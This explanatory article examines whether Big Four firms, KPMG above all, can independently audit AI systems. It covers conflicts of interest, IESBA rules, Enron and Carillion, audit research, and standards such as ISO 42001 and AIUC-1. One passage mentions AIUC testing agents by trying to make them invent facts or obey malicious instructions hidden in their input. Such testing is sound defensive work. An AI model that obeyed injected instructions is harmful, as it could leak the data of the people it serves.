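# The debate over Big Four accounting firms such as KPMG as auditors of AI

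## What do KPMG and the other Big Four firms sell as AI assurance?

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting and professional services networks. They are best known as auditors, who examine a company's published accounts and give an opinion that investors and lenders can use. They also sell tax advice and consulting, which now includes a good deal of work introducing AI into companies. Since 2025 they have also been promoting AI assurance, a service that checks whether a client's AI systems work as intended and whether the client governs them properly. In the autumn of 2026, six US companies agreed to hire external AI safety auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord.

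### Building, advising and giving an opinion

A bank that wants an AI system to read loan applications and recommend which ones to refuse could hire an accounting firm to build it. The firm would choose the model, connect it to the bank's records and put it into service. Or the bank could hire the firm to advise on controls, the rules and checks around the system, such as who may change the model, when a human must review a refusal, and how staff would notice errors increasing. Both jobs are advisory work, which is paid help to design, choose, build or run something. The firm gives no independent opinion for outsiders and needs to satisfy only the bank, which pays for the work.

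Giving an opinion on the system is a different job, called assurance. An independent professional reaches a conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that others can rely on. The bank still pays, but the reader is now someone who cannot inspect the system, such as a regulator or an investor considering buying the loans. The firm therefore needs a definite subject, criteria to judge it by, and enough evidence for a conclusion it is willing to sign. Accountants call the formal version an attestation, a report in which the practitioner gives an opinion either on the subject itself or on a claim about it, such as the bank's claim that its controls over the model worked throughout the year.

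The subject of the opinion matters because the bank could get a clean report on its controls and still have a rather bad model. An opinion that the controls worked does not cover whether the model treats applicants fairly. The firm's earlier work also matters, since a firm that built the system or designed its controls would be judging its own work (accountants call this the self-review threat).

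Firms use the term "AI assurance" loosely, to sell signed opinions as well as testing, reviews and advice.

### KPMG's four assurance services

KPMG's US firm launched its AI assurance services on 25 September 2025. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists four of them, and KPMG describes only one as formal, independent assurance.

The first item on KPMG's list combines model risk assessments, control testing and "quantitative assessments". Its staff identify what could go wrong with a model, review whether the client's controls are well designed and effective, and then test the system themselves with statistical and performance-based methods. They might test the loan system by running several thousand old applications through it and checking whether the borrowers it refused had repaid their loans. Model validation is a narrower service, in which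 KPMG tests a model's accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulation.

Either can produce serious evidence, but as KPMG describes them, neither ends with an opinion for outsiders. The client gets findings and decides what to do about them, so this is advisory work in the sense above, even when the tester did not help develop the model. A particular contract might require more.

Real-time systems assessments are harder to classify. KPMG examines a new system or an AI-related update while the client is still installing it, and checks for changes that affect the controls over financial reporting. According to KPMG's *Technology Assurance*, clients get "objective assurance", live feedback for the project team, suggestions for cheaper automated controls, and early warning of risks so that the project stays on track. Suggestions made during the project probably help the client, but this work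 is closer to advice than to an independent verdict at the end.

The remaining service is "AI assurance and attestation", in which KPMG gives formal assurance on an AI system against a defined standard or framework. The examples in the launch are SOC (reports on a service provider's controls), FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), SWIFT (the network through which banks send payment messages) and HITRUST (a framework for protecting sensitive data). None of them began as a standard for AI. KPMG says SOC attestation covers controls over security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. The bank's regulator could learn from a clean SOC report that the loan system protects its data and processes it properly, but not whether the model refuses the right people. There is still little agreement on what standard could be used to assess that.

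KPMG aims these services at banks, healthcare companies and retailers. International Accounting Bulletin reported that it also targets technology companies and AI start-ups. Christian Peo, who runs KPMG's US audit practice, and Rob Fisher, who runs advisory, spoke for the firm about the launch. Fisher summed up KPMG's commercial case by arguing that "deploying the technology and prioritizing trust aren't separate initiatives".

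KPMG is a group of legally separate firms in 138 countries, and some use the term "AI assurance" more broadly than others. In Australia, KPMG's *Helping organisations build confidence in AI* applies it to strategy, business cases, operating models and the installation of security tools, as well as some control testing. In Singapore, KPMG offers an "independent assessment" of a company's AI governance, systems, security and readiness for regulation. The assessment is explicitly not a certification, and *Trusted AI Assurance*, on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board, a government agency, describes it as "coupled with consultancy guidance" from KPMG or its partners.

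KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* defines assurance in terms much closer to attestation, as testing, examining evidence and reporting on management's controls and its claims about responsible use. But KPMG's US brochure, *AI Trust* (2026), says assurance "helps organizations ensure they have the necessary processes, controls, and procedures", which reads like advice. A buyer cannot tell from the name which service is on offer, so it is worth asking whether KPMG will sign an opinion, on what subject, against which criteria, and whether anyone but the client may rely on it.

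### The other side of KPMG's business

Advisory work is KPMG's largest source of revenue. In the year to 30 September 2025, its member firms earned $16.4 billion from advisory (about 41% of the total), $14.1 billion from audit (35%) and $9.3 billion from tax and legal services, according to KPMG's *US$39.8 billion global revenues* (2025). Audit grew faster than advisory, by 6.0% against 2.9% in local currencies, and KPMG attributes part of that growth to demand for assurance. The figures don't list AI separately, so they don't show how much KPMG earns from checking AI and how much from installing it.

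The assurance services belong to a larger suite, AI Trust, which KPMG launched in May 2025 with ServiceNow, a company whose cloud software automates office workflows. SecurityBrief's *KPMG launches AI Trust suite to aid risk & compliance efforts* describes its parts. An intake evaluation sorts proposed AI projects by risk, and a central inventory tracks the client's AI systems and applies policies to them. Clients validate each system before launch, and a monitoring tool tracks which regulations apply as the rules change. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, do some of this work. In the loan example, KPMG is selling the bank controls that someone might later have to give an opinion on.

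By October 2025 the suite had grown to eight services. KPMG's *AI Trust* (2025) lists assurance alongside governance, security, and "AI development and deployment". In the small print, KPMG warns that it may not be able to sell some or all of these services to its audit clients or their affiliates. The warning does not mention clients who buy AI assurance.

KPMG also builds AI systems. Crowdfund Insider's *KPMG Enhances Agentic AI Capabilities and Expands Enterprise Data Solutions* (2025) reports that the US firm makes custom agents for clients on Oracle's platforms, including ones that handle invoices, explain changes in profit, and help finance staff close the books faster. Those tasks feed into financial reporting, where KPMG checks for problems in its real-time assessments. In July 2026 KPMG and Microsoft (2026) announced a wider partnership to help clients put agents "into production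 with governance, security and controls in place". Their announcement includes the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants among its satisfied customers.

On 19 May 2026 KPMG (2026) announced a global alliance with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. KPMG is putting Claude into its platform for tax and legal clients, and the two companies will develop products together. KPMG's US firm also becomes a preferred consultant for bringing Anthropic's AI to businesses owned by private equity firms. The companies promise to "embed cybersecurity, risk, and AI assurance" in the way AI systems are designed and run. Assurance here is part of building the systems, and it is hard to read it as an outsider's conclusion about the result.

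OpenAI is KPMG's client, supplier and sales partner. *KPMG and OpenAI bet the future of software is 'headless'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 21 July that OpenAI had hired KPMG to build an internal platform for its supply chain and order fulfilment. The two now sell that approach to other companies. KPMG (2026) says that its senior engineers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, and that it holds the top tier of partner status. The alliance also covers KPMG's software for state and local governments and some cyber defence work. This work is not closely related to the training or safety testing of OpenAI's models.

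ServiceNow is in a similar position. It supplies the software behind AI Trust and, according to *KPMG To Help ServiceNow Turn HR Into An AI-Powered Showcase* (Kovar, 2026), has hired KPMG to overhaul its own human resources operations with AI.

On 1 October 2026, KPMG's US firm moved its relationships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud and the data company Databricks into a new unit, whose head reports directly to the chief executive. The unit will also start AI businesses. *KPMG reorgs AI division to create new incubator* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that KPMG might fold these businesses back into the firm, spin them out with outside capital, or run them as joint ventures, sharing ownership with one of the technology vendors.

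### Deloitte, EY and PwC

KPMG was not the first of the Big Four to discuss AI assurance publicly. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), published in the Financial Times on 2 June 2025, reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing AI assurance services. The firms hoped their reputations in financial audit would win them work checking whether, for example, self-driving cars and cancer-detection programs perform as they should.

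Kissin compared the plan with the firms' earlier success in selling assurance on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, where companies pay an auditor to check what they publish about matters such as their emissions. The comparison is about revenue, and it is less clear whether the technique carries over as well, because last year's emissions don't change after a company measures them, while a model may change during use.

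Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, called AI assurance "critical" to the adoption of AI. He argued that companies will want it for the AI that manages their important functions, and that consumers will want it when they start trusting AI with their health or money. Tedder has the service to sell, but some evidence supported his forecast. A few insurers had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer service chatbots, and UK government research had found higher demand in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals.

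Pragasen Morgan, who leads on technology risk at EY in the UK, was also cautious in the article. He thought neither EY nor its three Big Four rivals were ready to give complete assurance on an AI model "just yet". He pointed to the liability a firm would face if an AI product it had assured went wrong, and noted that models keep changing and do not always react the same way to the same situation.

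PwC moved first when its US firm launched "Assurance for AI" the next day, which PwC (2025) called "first-to-market". The British firm followed on 22 July with an unusually clear account of what it was selling. PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance on a client's controls around AI, under the standards of recognised bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, and describes this as distinct from its existing advisory, testing and validation work. By that distinction, the first two items on KPMG's list would mostly count as advisory work. PwC UK's opinion is about the controls, so it stops short of what Morgan said nobody was ready to do.

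PwC has since added an "AI Risk Report", which falls under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' body, according to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*. In February 2026, PwC's Canadian firm began certifying companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026) reports the firm's statement that it was the first of the Big Four to do so.

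Deloitte puts less emphasis on the boundary between advisory and assurance. On 12 August 2026, Deloitte (2026) expanded its AI Controls and Assurance line, "combining advisory and assurance services" from early exploration to full deployment. Deloitte's *Emerging Assurance* offers attestation for AI together with "readiness services", which help clients prepare for attestation.

What EY sells now is the hardest to identify. EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* lists many emerging services, including algorithmic audits, checks on AI vendors and monitoring of AI agents, but mostly describes them as things that clients will need. It gives no launch date for any of them, which fits with Morgan's caution.

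### The size of the market

The best figures for the market cover the UK and are becoming dated. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (March 2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reported a government estimate that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK, of which only 84 specialised in it. Revenue was just over £1 billion, and the government thought the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035.

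Those numbers count whatever suppliers call assurance. Kissin noted that AI developers themselves supplied most of it, and that some of it was light-touch advice or a check against a single law. Tim Gordon, co-founder of the consultancy Best Practice AI, told ICAEW that more assurers were probably still working out what to do than were providing assurance.

The Big Four are entering this market with established names and a large business in advising on AI and installing it. They present that experience as a reason to trust their judgement of AI systems, but critics doubt that firms with such a business can judge independently.

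## Can a firm that sells AI consulting judge AI independently?

A firm that both installs AI and gives opinions on it can face four conflicts of interest. It may have to judge its own work, risk losing other business from the client, or criticise an AI vendor whose products it sells. The organisation it judges also usually pays for the opinion. The accountants' ethics code addresses all four conflicts to some extent, but outside financial audit it mostly requires firms to weigh and reduce the risk, and forbids fairly little.

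Most of the evidence on these conflicts comes from financial auditing. It applies to the AI work of KPMG and its rivals by analogy, and the analogy fits some of the conflicts better than others.

### How the conflicts work

Self-review is the easiest problem to see. Consultants who spent six months choosing a model and designing its controls already think they chose well. If their colleagues later test the system and find it defective, the firm has to tell the client that it sold them a bad system, and it may have to pay for the repair. Even honest testers may share the builders' assumptions and overlook the same flaws.

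Fees from other work for a client can compromise an auditor's independence even if the firm had nothing to do with the AI system it is auditing. A partner who signs a damning opinion puts the firm's consulting contract with that client at risk, and the contract may be worth far more than the audit fee.

An audit firm's ties to an AI vendor can affect its independence even when the client has bought nothing else from the firm. KPMG, for instance, has alliances with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. If a firm in that position traced a serious fault in a client's system to the vendor's model, reporting the fault would damage a product the firm helps sell to other clients.

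Any assessor the client hires is paid by the party it judges, even a small specialist with no consulting business. That conflict is therefore a poor reason to prefer the specialist to a Big Four firm, unless somebody else pays. The client can also influence what the assessor examines. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation", in which the AI vendor first identifies its own risks and so helps to set the criteria. This is sensible because the vendor knows the system best, but a vendor could also use the negotiation to steer the assessor away from problems it wants to hide.

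### An invented example: the bank's chatbot

If a bank paid a firm £4 million to deploy a customer service chatbot and £200,000 for a formal opinion on it, the firm would earn 20 times as much from deploying the chatbot as from assessing it.

The relevant rules are in the international code for accountants, which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes for national professional bodies to adopt or use as a basis for their own. Part 4B, which covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of financial statements, requires a firm to identify threats to its independence, evaluate them, and reduce them to an acceptable level. To decide whether a level is acceptable, the firm asks whether a reasonable and informed third party, who need not be an accountant, would probably reach the same conclusion (IESBA, 2026).

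This case involves all the conflicts except possibly the vendor tie, which depends on whose model the firm installed. Part 4B gives a nearly identical example of a possible self-review threat, in which a firm designs or implements an IT system and then gives assurance on a report about it. Even so, the code does not ban the combination. The firm could use different staff for the two jobs, or have someone who was not involved review the work, and the definition of a suitable reviewer does not require an outsider. If such safeguards are not enough, the firm must change the scope of the consulting, give it up, or end the assurance engagement.

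Finishing the deployment before the audit starts does not solve the problem. The firm must be independent during both the audit and the period its report covers, and it must also consider whether its earlier services threaten that independence.

The firm may never take on management's responsibilities for the thing it is judging, which include operating, maintaining or monitoring the relevant IT system. If the £4 million includes running the chatbot for a year, the firm cannot give assurance on the chatbot for that year. It also may never charge an assurance fee that depends on the result.

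The rules are stricter in financial audit. If the firm audited the bank's accounts, the code would forbid any consulting that might create a self-review threat to that audit, because a bank is a "public interest entity". Under Part 4B, the bank's status only raises expectations about independence when the results will go to the public or a regulator. If they go to a regulator, the code encourages, but does not require, the firm to disclose the self-review threat and how it responded.

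The code also places little restriction on the £4 million. Part 4B states that being paid by the client creates a self-interest threat, but it sets no limit on consulting fees relative to assurance fees. Its test for dependence is whether the client provides a large share of the firm's income, or of the income from one partner's clients. If this firm earns £3 billion a year, the bank provides 0.14% of it, too little to make the firm dependent. If the partner's clients bring in £10 million, the bank provides 42%, and the partner could lose a lot if the bank left. The code suggests reducing that threat by ensuring that the client's fees do not significantly influence the partner's pay.

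Suppose the firm still deploys the chatbot, but the £200,000 pays for an opinion on a different system, a lending model built by the bank's own staff. The firm would mostly avoid reviewing its own work, unless the lending model relied on controls the firm had designed for the chatbot. It could also keep operating the chatbot, since the ban on management responsibilities covers only the subject of the assurance. But the bank would still be paying for the opinion and paying the firm other fees, and the firm must evaluate both. I think this case is more troubling than it looks, because the firm would still receive the £4 million even if separate teams did the two jobs.

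In a third version, an insurer that has never bought consulting from the firm pays it £200,000 for an opinion on a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a model from a vendor whose products the firm resells. The firm is not reviewing its own work and has no other contract with the insurer to lose, so the remaining concerns are the insurer's fee and the firm's tie to the vendor. Part 4B bars a firm from having a close business relationship with an assurance client unless any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. Its examples include reselling, joint marketing and joint product development. But the client here is the insurer, so the rule does not apply to the vendor. The firm must also evaluate its ties to "other parties in relation to the engagement". The examples given are whoever commissions the work or measures the results, not technology suppliers,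 though a careful firm would include the vendor anyway.

The strong rule would apply if the vendor itself hired the firm. KPMG and Anthropic are developing products together, so before giving formal assurance on Anthropic's systems, KPMG would have to show that the relationship was insignificant to both companies. That would be hard to show, given how they announced it. However, if a report has restricted circulation and its intended readers understand and explicitly agree to looser terms, the rule on business relationships need cover only the people on the engagement and their families.

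All of this assumes that the £200,000 is for formal assurance. According to IESBA, accountants in public practice who are not performing assurance need to follow only the code's general parts. Those parts require objectivity and cover conflicts of interest, but they do not include the independence rules in Part 4B. A firm that sold the bank a "model validation" without giving an opinion for outsiders could avoid those rules, even if it called the service AI assurance in its brochure.

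### Enron and Carillion

Critics of combining audit and consulting usually start with Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after using off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. The Powers report, an investigation commissioned by Enron's board, found in February 2002 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on transactions involving two sets of these partnerships, LJM and Chewco. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on how Enron had treated those transactions, a clear case of self-review.

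But Andersen had other reasons to please Enron. The audit fee alone was very large, and a partner's internal email from February 2001 described a discussion of whether total fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in March Andersen removed him from his role on the account after Enron complained. A firm with no consulting business could have given in to the same pressure. A badly conflicted auditor can fail disastrously, as Andersen did, but the case doesn't show how much of the harm came from consulting.

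Congress nevertheless acted against consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a US-listed company from providing that client with:

- bookkeeping
- design and implementation of financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions or human resources work
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
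- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

Other services, including tax advice, need approval from the company's audit committee. The ban on financial systems work comes closest to covering AI deployment, but it applies only to companies whose financial statements the firm audits. Giving assurance on a company's AI does not make the firm its financial auditor.

KPMG's audits of Carillion failed in a different way. KPMG audited the British construction and outsourcing company for 19 years, until Carillion collapsed in January 2018. In October 2023 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, fined KPMG £21 million over its audits for the years 2013 to 2016. The FRC reduced the fine from £30 million because KPMG had cooperated and admitted its failings. It found that KPMG had not gathered enough evidence on whether Carillion could keep trading, and had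 not properly challenged management's estimates even when they looked unreasonable.

These are findings of poor work, and the case against KPMG did not depend on consulting. Client payment may have played a part, since an auditor that has kept a client for 19 years has some reason to avoid disputes with it, but the findings do not establish that. A tribunal had already fined KPMG £14.4 million in 2022 because its staff gave FRC inspectors false or misleading information about audits including Carillion's. KPMG discovered this misconduct and reported it to the FRC itself, which helped to reduce the fine from £20 million.

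### Do consulting fees damage audits?

Researchers have looked beyond the two famous scandals for the same effect across thousands of companies. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) compared the non-audit fees that US companies began disclosing in 2001 with signs that managers were manipulating profits. These signs included large discretionary accruals (accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit between years) and earnings that only just met forecasts. Companies that bought more non-audit services showed more of both.

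Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) tested auditors' independence more directly by checking whether they warned that financially distressed clients might not survive. Clients hate this warning, and it can frighten off lenders. Auditors earning larger non-audit fees were no less likely to give it. The researchers thought that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the gain from keeping a client happy.

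The two studies measure different things, and both are correlational. A fast-growing company might buy a lot of consulting and have unusual accruals without either causing the other. When Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) took better account of company performance, they found no systematic evidence that non-audit fees had compromised auditors.

The 2004 study by William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz is probably the most relevant to AI because it separated the types of consulting. It compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial information systems had no significant link with corrections. Fees for unspecified services had some link, while companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful. DeFond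 and Jieying Zhang's 2014 review of archival auditing research found little consistent evidence that non-audit services reduce the actual quality of audits, and rather more evidence that they make investors doubt the auditor's independence.

This is better news for the Big Four than Enron would suggest. But I would not lean on it heavily for AI.

If lawsuits and reputation keep auditors honest, they are likely to work less well for AI. Failed financial audits are fairly easy to spot because companies go bankrupt or correct their accounts, and investors sue. A chatbot that misleads one customer in 500 leaves no such record, so a lenient opinion on it is less likely to lead to a lawsuit or damage the firm's reputation. Enron also paid about as much for consulting as for auditing, while the bank in the example pays 20 times as much for consulting.

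### The accountants' reply

The profession replies that it has long managed these conflicts and has rules that others lack. The Journal of Accountancy article, written by a staff writer at the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), concedes that other professionals could audit AI. It argues that certified public accountants have an advantage because licensing holds them to objectivity and independence in all their engagements. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, adds that their standards "have gone through due process".

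ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner, made a similar case at a conference run by the English accountants' body. He said that existing global standards already cover ethics, independence and conflicts of interest, and that "a huge amount" of this could be developed further for AI. Both speakers represent people who want to sell the service, but they have a point. A Big Four firm giving formal assurance must maintain a quality management system, document how it dealt with threats to its independence, and turn down work when safeguards are not enough. KPMG already warns that it may be unable to sell some AI services to its audit clients. An assessor from outside the profession may have no comparable duties.

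Enforcement carries over less well. The FRC inspects audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, publishes the results, and can fine the firms. Even with that scrutiny, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that inspections of the largest firms still produce findings on ethics and independence, although it sees sustained overall improvement at those firms. No regulator runs a comparable programme for opinions on AI. Professional bodies can discipline their members, and in the US other accountants review samples of a firm's attestation work, but these checks come from within the profession.

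A licence also cannot help much when the service does not require one. Supkis Cheek says her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because some places regulate the word "assurance". *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the AICPA was considering how technology and private equity investment affect the independence rules.

Separating audit from consulting is a more drastic answer, and the firms have tried it. EY sold its consulting business in 2000, KPMG floated its own in 2001 and PwC sold its business to IBM in 2002. All three later built new consulting businesses. EY planned another split but abandoned it in 2023. *Scandals at top firms spur calls for shakeup in Australia* (Whitney, 2026) reported new demands for reform in June.

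In the UK, the Big Four agreed to run their audit practices separately without splitting up the firms. Each audit practice has its own board and should not depend on subsidies from the rest of the firm, and audit partners' pay should reflect their audit work. This reduces the influence of other fees, because the partner who signs the opinion gains less from a consulting sale. It does less to address self-review, because the firm's name is still on both pieces of work. The client also still pays the firm. The separation would help AI assurance only if the firms put that work in the audit practice. When KPMG's US firm launched its AI assurance services, the heads of both audit and advisory spoke for them.

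The FRC has addressed a related problem, but only for financial audits. On 16 November 2026 it published guidance for auditors who use AI to learn about a company and then share the insights with it or give it access to the technology. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC sees a greater risk to independence when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. If the auditor uses technology that the client lacks, outsiders may suspect that it is demonstrating the product as a "basis for winning future work", according to *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026). The guidance explains existing requirements without adding new ones, and it does not stop auditors from using AI or reporting the problems that auditing standards require them to report.

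*UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes this as a warning against overhyping AI to sell additional services. The guidance does not cover AI assurance, but firms that provide it face the same temptation. An assurance team might find that the bank monitors its chatbot badly, and the firm might have a monitoring tool to sell. Part 4B would require the firm to assess the threat to its independence before selling the tool. If the firm installed the tool and gave an opinion on the bank's monitoring the next year, it would be reviewing its own work.

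## Who is qualified to audit AI, and against what standard?

An assessor with no conflicts of interest may still be unable to judge an AI system. It needs criteria for what counts as a good system, a method for gathering evidence and reaching a conclusion, and staff who can prove their competence. Critics of AI assurance say all three are missing. They are largely right about criteria and competence, but accountants have had a general method for years. The White House accord requires an external auditor but doesn't set any qualifications for one.

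### How a certified company can have a bad model

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard issued in December 2023, provides criteria for how organisations manage AI. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), it covers the policies, objectives and processes they need to develop, provide or use AI responsibly. To be certified, a company must decide who is responsible for its AI, assess the risks, and keep monitoring its systems.

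All of this can go well while the model itself is bad. Suppose the bank with the loan model has a policy against deploying any model that wrongly refuses more than 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. The bank tests the model on 10,000 such applicants, of whom 9,000 are employees and 1,000 are self-employed. The model wrongly refuses 540 of the employees (6%) and 260 of the self-employed (26%). The total is 800, or 8%, so the model passes, and a manager signs the result and files it.

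A certification auditor would find a policy, a test, a responsible manager and a complete record, and could properly certify the bank. The model would still turn away good self-employed borrowers more than four times as often as good employees. A sharp auditor might ask why the bank never looked at the two groups separately, since the standard expects the bank to consider how its AI affects people. But the auditor only has to judge how the bank manages its models, not rerun the test. The certificate has some value, because a bank with no records and nobody in charge would probably miss worse faults than this one.

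ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets requirements for the skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures of bodies that certify companies against 42001. Accreditation services can use it to decide which of those bodies to recognise. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was still developing its scheme in September 2025. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, called 42006 a helpful tool but warned that people assume it covers more than it does. It applies to "a very specific audit", the one against 42001, so it does not cover a firm that tests a chatbot for bias or gives an opinion on a lending model.

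The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, presented 42006 as a remedy for a disorderly market. It warned that month that "hundreds" of "unchecked" groups were selling AI audits, and that many of them also developed their own AI. CAalley's *New UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on ‘wild west’* (2025), a repost of a Financial Times article, quotes BSI's Mark Thirlwell on the potential for "radically different levels of assessment". BSI also cited a shortage of qualified auditors. BSI sells AI testing itself, so it stands to gain if buyers become more selective. Its warning covered the whole market, and the article mentions the Big Four only as larger competitors of the boutique companies. The concern about auditors that also develop AI applies to the Big Four by analogy, because they develop it too.

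In the same article, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who researches AI audits at UC Berkeley, said that many assessors use proprietary standards whose quality outsiders cannot check. The 42006 standard does not solve this problem. Raji did not single out the Big Four either, but the criticism would apply to any of them that judged a client's AI against its own in-house framework.

### A method without criteria

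Accountants' strongest case for auditing AI is their method. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote ISAE 3000 for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. The standard covers how a firm accepts and plans an engagement, gathers evidence and reports. The firm can offer reasonable assurance, doing enough work to state a positive opinion, as in a financial audit. It can also offer limited assurance, doing less work and reporting only whether it found anything that suggests a material problem.

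This method isn't limited to financial subjects, so a firm could use it on the loan model. However, ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria and does not supply any. The bank would pass if the firm tested its claim that the model wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of good applicants, but would fail badly if the claim were that the model wrongly refuses no group more than 1.5 times as often as another. The firm must judge whether the criteria are suitable, and readers can find out which ones it used, but two honest firms could still give opposite opinions on the same model.

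In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Mallowah says that standards such as ISAE 3000 "can be applied to AI Assurance", but that how far they are sufficient, and what further guidance or standards the field needs, are open to debate. She had already said, when ISO/IEC 42006 came out, that no "overarching and comprehensive" framework for AI assurance existed. ICAEW is therefore claiming, correctly, that the profession knows how to run an assurance engagement, but it leaves open what a good AI system looks like.

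North American accountants have made stronger claims. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA and called accountants "uniquely positioned" to close the trust gap. "Uniquely" is hard to defend, since most of the technical skills needed to audit AI come from other professions.

### Tests of the AI itself

Of the standards accountants are adopting, AIUC-1 comes closest to providing criteria for an AI system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures AI agents, wrote the standard for them. AIUC runs technical tests, such as trying to make the agent invent facts or obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. A separate auditor, whom the agent's vendor chooses, collects evidence about the vendor's controls and writes the report.

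The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification on 19 October 2026. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established examination of a service provider's controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The combination is sensible because a SOC 2 report can show that a company protects its data, and an AIUC-1 test can show whether a stranger can trick the company's AI agent into handing that data over.

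The offering is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch is expected in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the criteria behind SOC 2 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

Even then the certification will have limits. It covers business risk, which is narrower than risk to the public, and a test result describes one product as it was on the day of the test. AIUC also has its own conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Insurers have a good reason to test agents rigorously because they have to pay when agents fail, but AIUC also earns money from certificates, which gives it a reason to approve them.

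KPMG has undergone both kinds of assessment as a client. Its US firm gained an ISO 42001 certificate in November 2025 from Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, according to KPMG (2025). In August 2026 it became the first of the Big Four with an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers only one product, the agent platform aIQ Capture. KPMG (2026) says the platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, and CFO Dive reports that, according to KPMG, the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

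This is decent evidence about aIQ Capture and about how the US firm manages its own AI, but neither certificate covers the ability of KPMG's auditors to test other organizations' models. KPMG is also joining the consortium of security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG goes on to audit clients against AIUC-1, it will be using a standard it had some say in.

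The Big Four don't have a clear lead in formal credentials. Schellman is also an accounting firm, though a much smaller one. Aprio, another US firm outside the Big Four, gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify organisations on the international AI governance standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, recommends ISO 42001 for "high-level AI governance" and AIUC-1 for the security of AI agents. This distinction is sound, though Sensiba has services to sell.

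### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, is mainly about the quality of assessors. The government found that some AI assurance certificates already existed but that their quality was difficult to judge. None were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

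It considered three models for improving quality:

- professionalisation, which means certifying or registering individuals who have the right skills
- process certification, a quality mark for a particular procedure such as a bias audit
- accreditation of whole firms that can show they are competent

The government preferred professionalisation for the near term, largely because the market was not ready for the alternatives. Accreditation depends on technical standards, and too few existed. The services also varied so much that one set of requirements was unlikely to suit them all. Process certification would be slow and expensive, and could keep smaller firms out. A comparable scheme for cybersecurity products takes six months to a year on average. Certification might also fix procedures while best practice was still changing, implying a consensus that did not exist.

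Certifying people avoids some of these problems and lets customers check whether an assessor employs qualified staff. Even so, the government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated industry body. It suggested starting certification with auditing, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field, and this would suit the Big Four. But a personal qualification would do little about the conflicts of interest described in the previous section, since a well-qualified auditor can still work for a firm that built the system being audited.

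In June 2026, the government announced a consortium to prepare for the new profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. None of the Big Four is a founding member, nor is ICAEW, although the vice-chair, Sharon Gunn, is a chartered accountant. Companies are represented through an industry advisory group led by the trade association techUK, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

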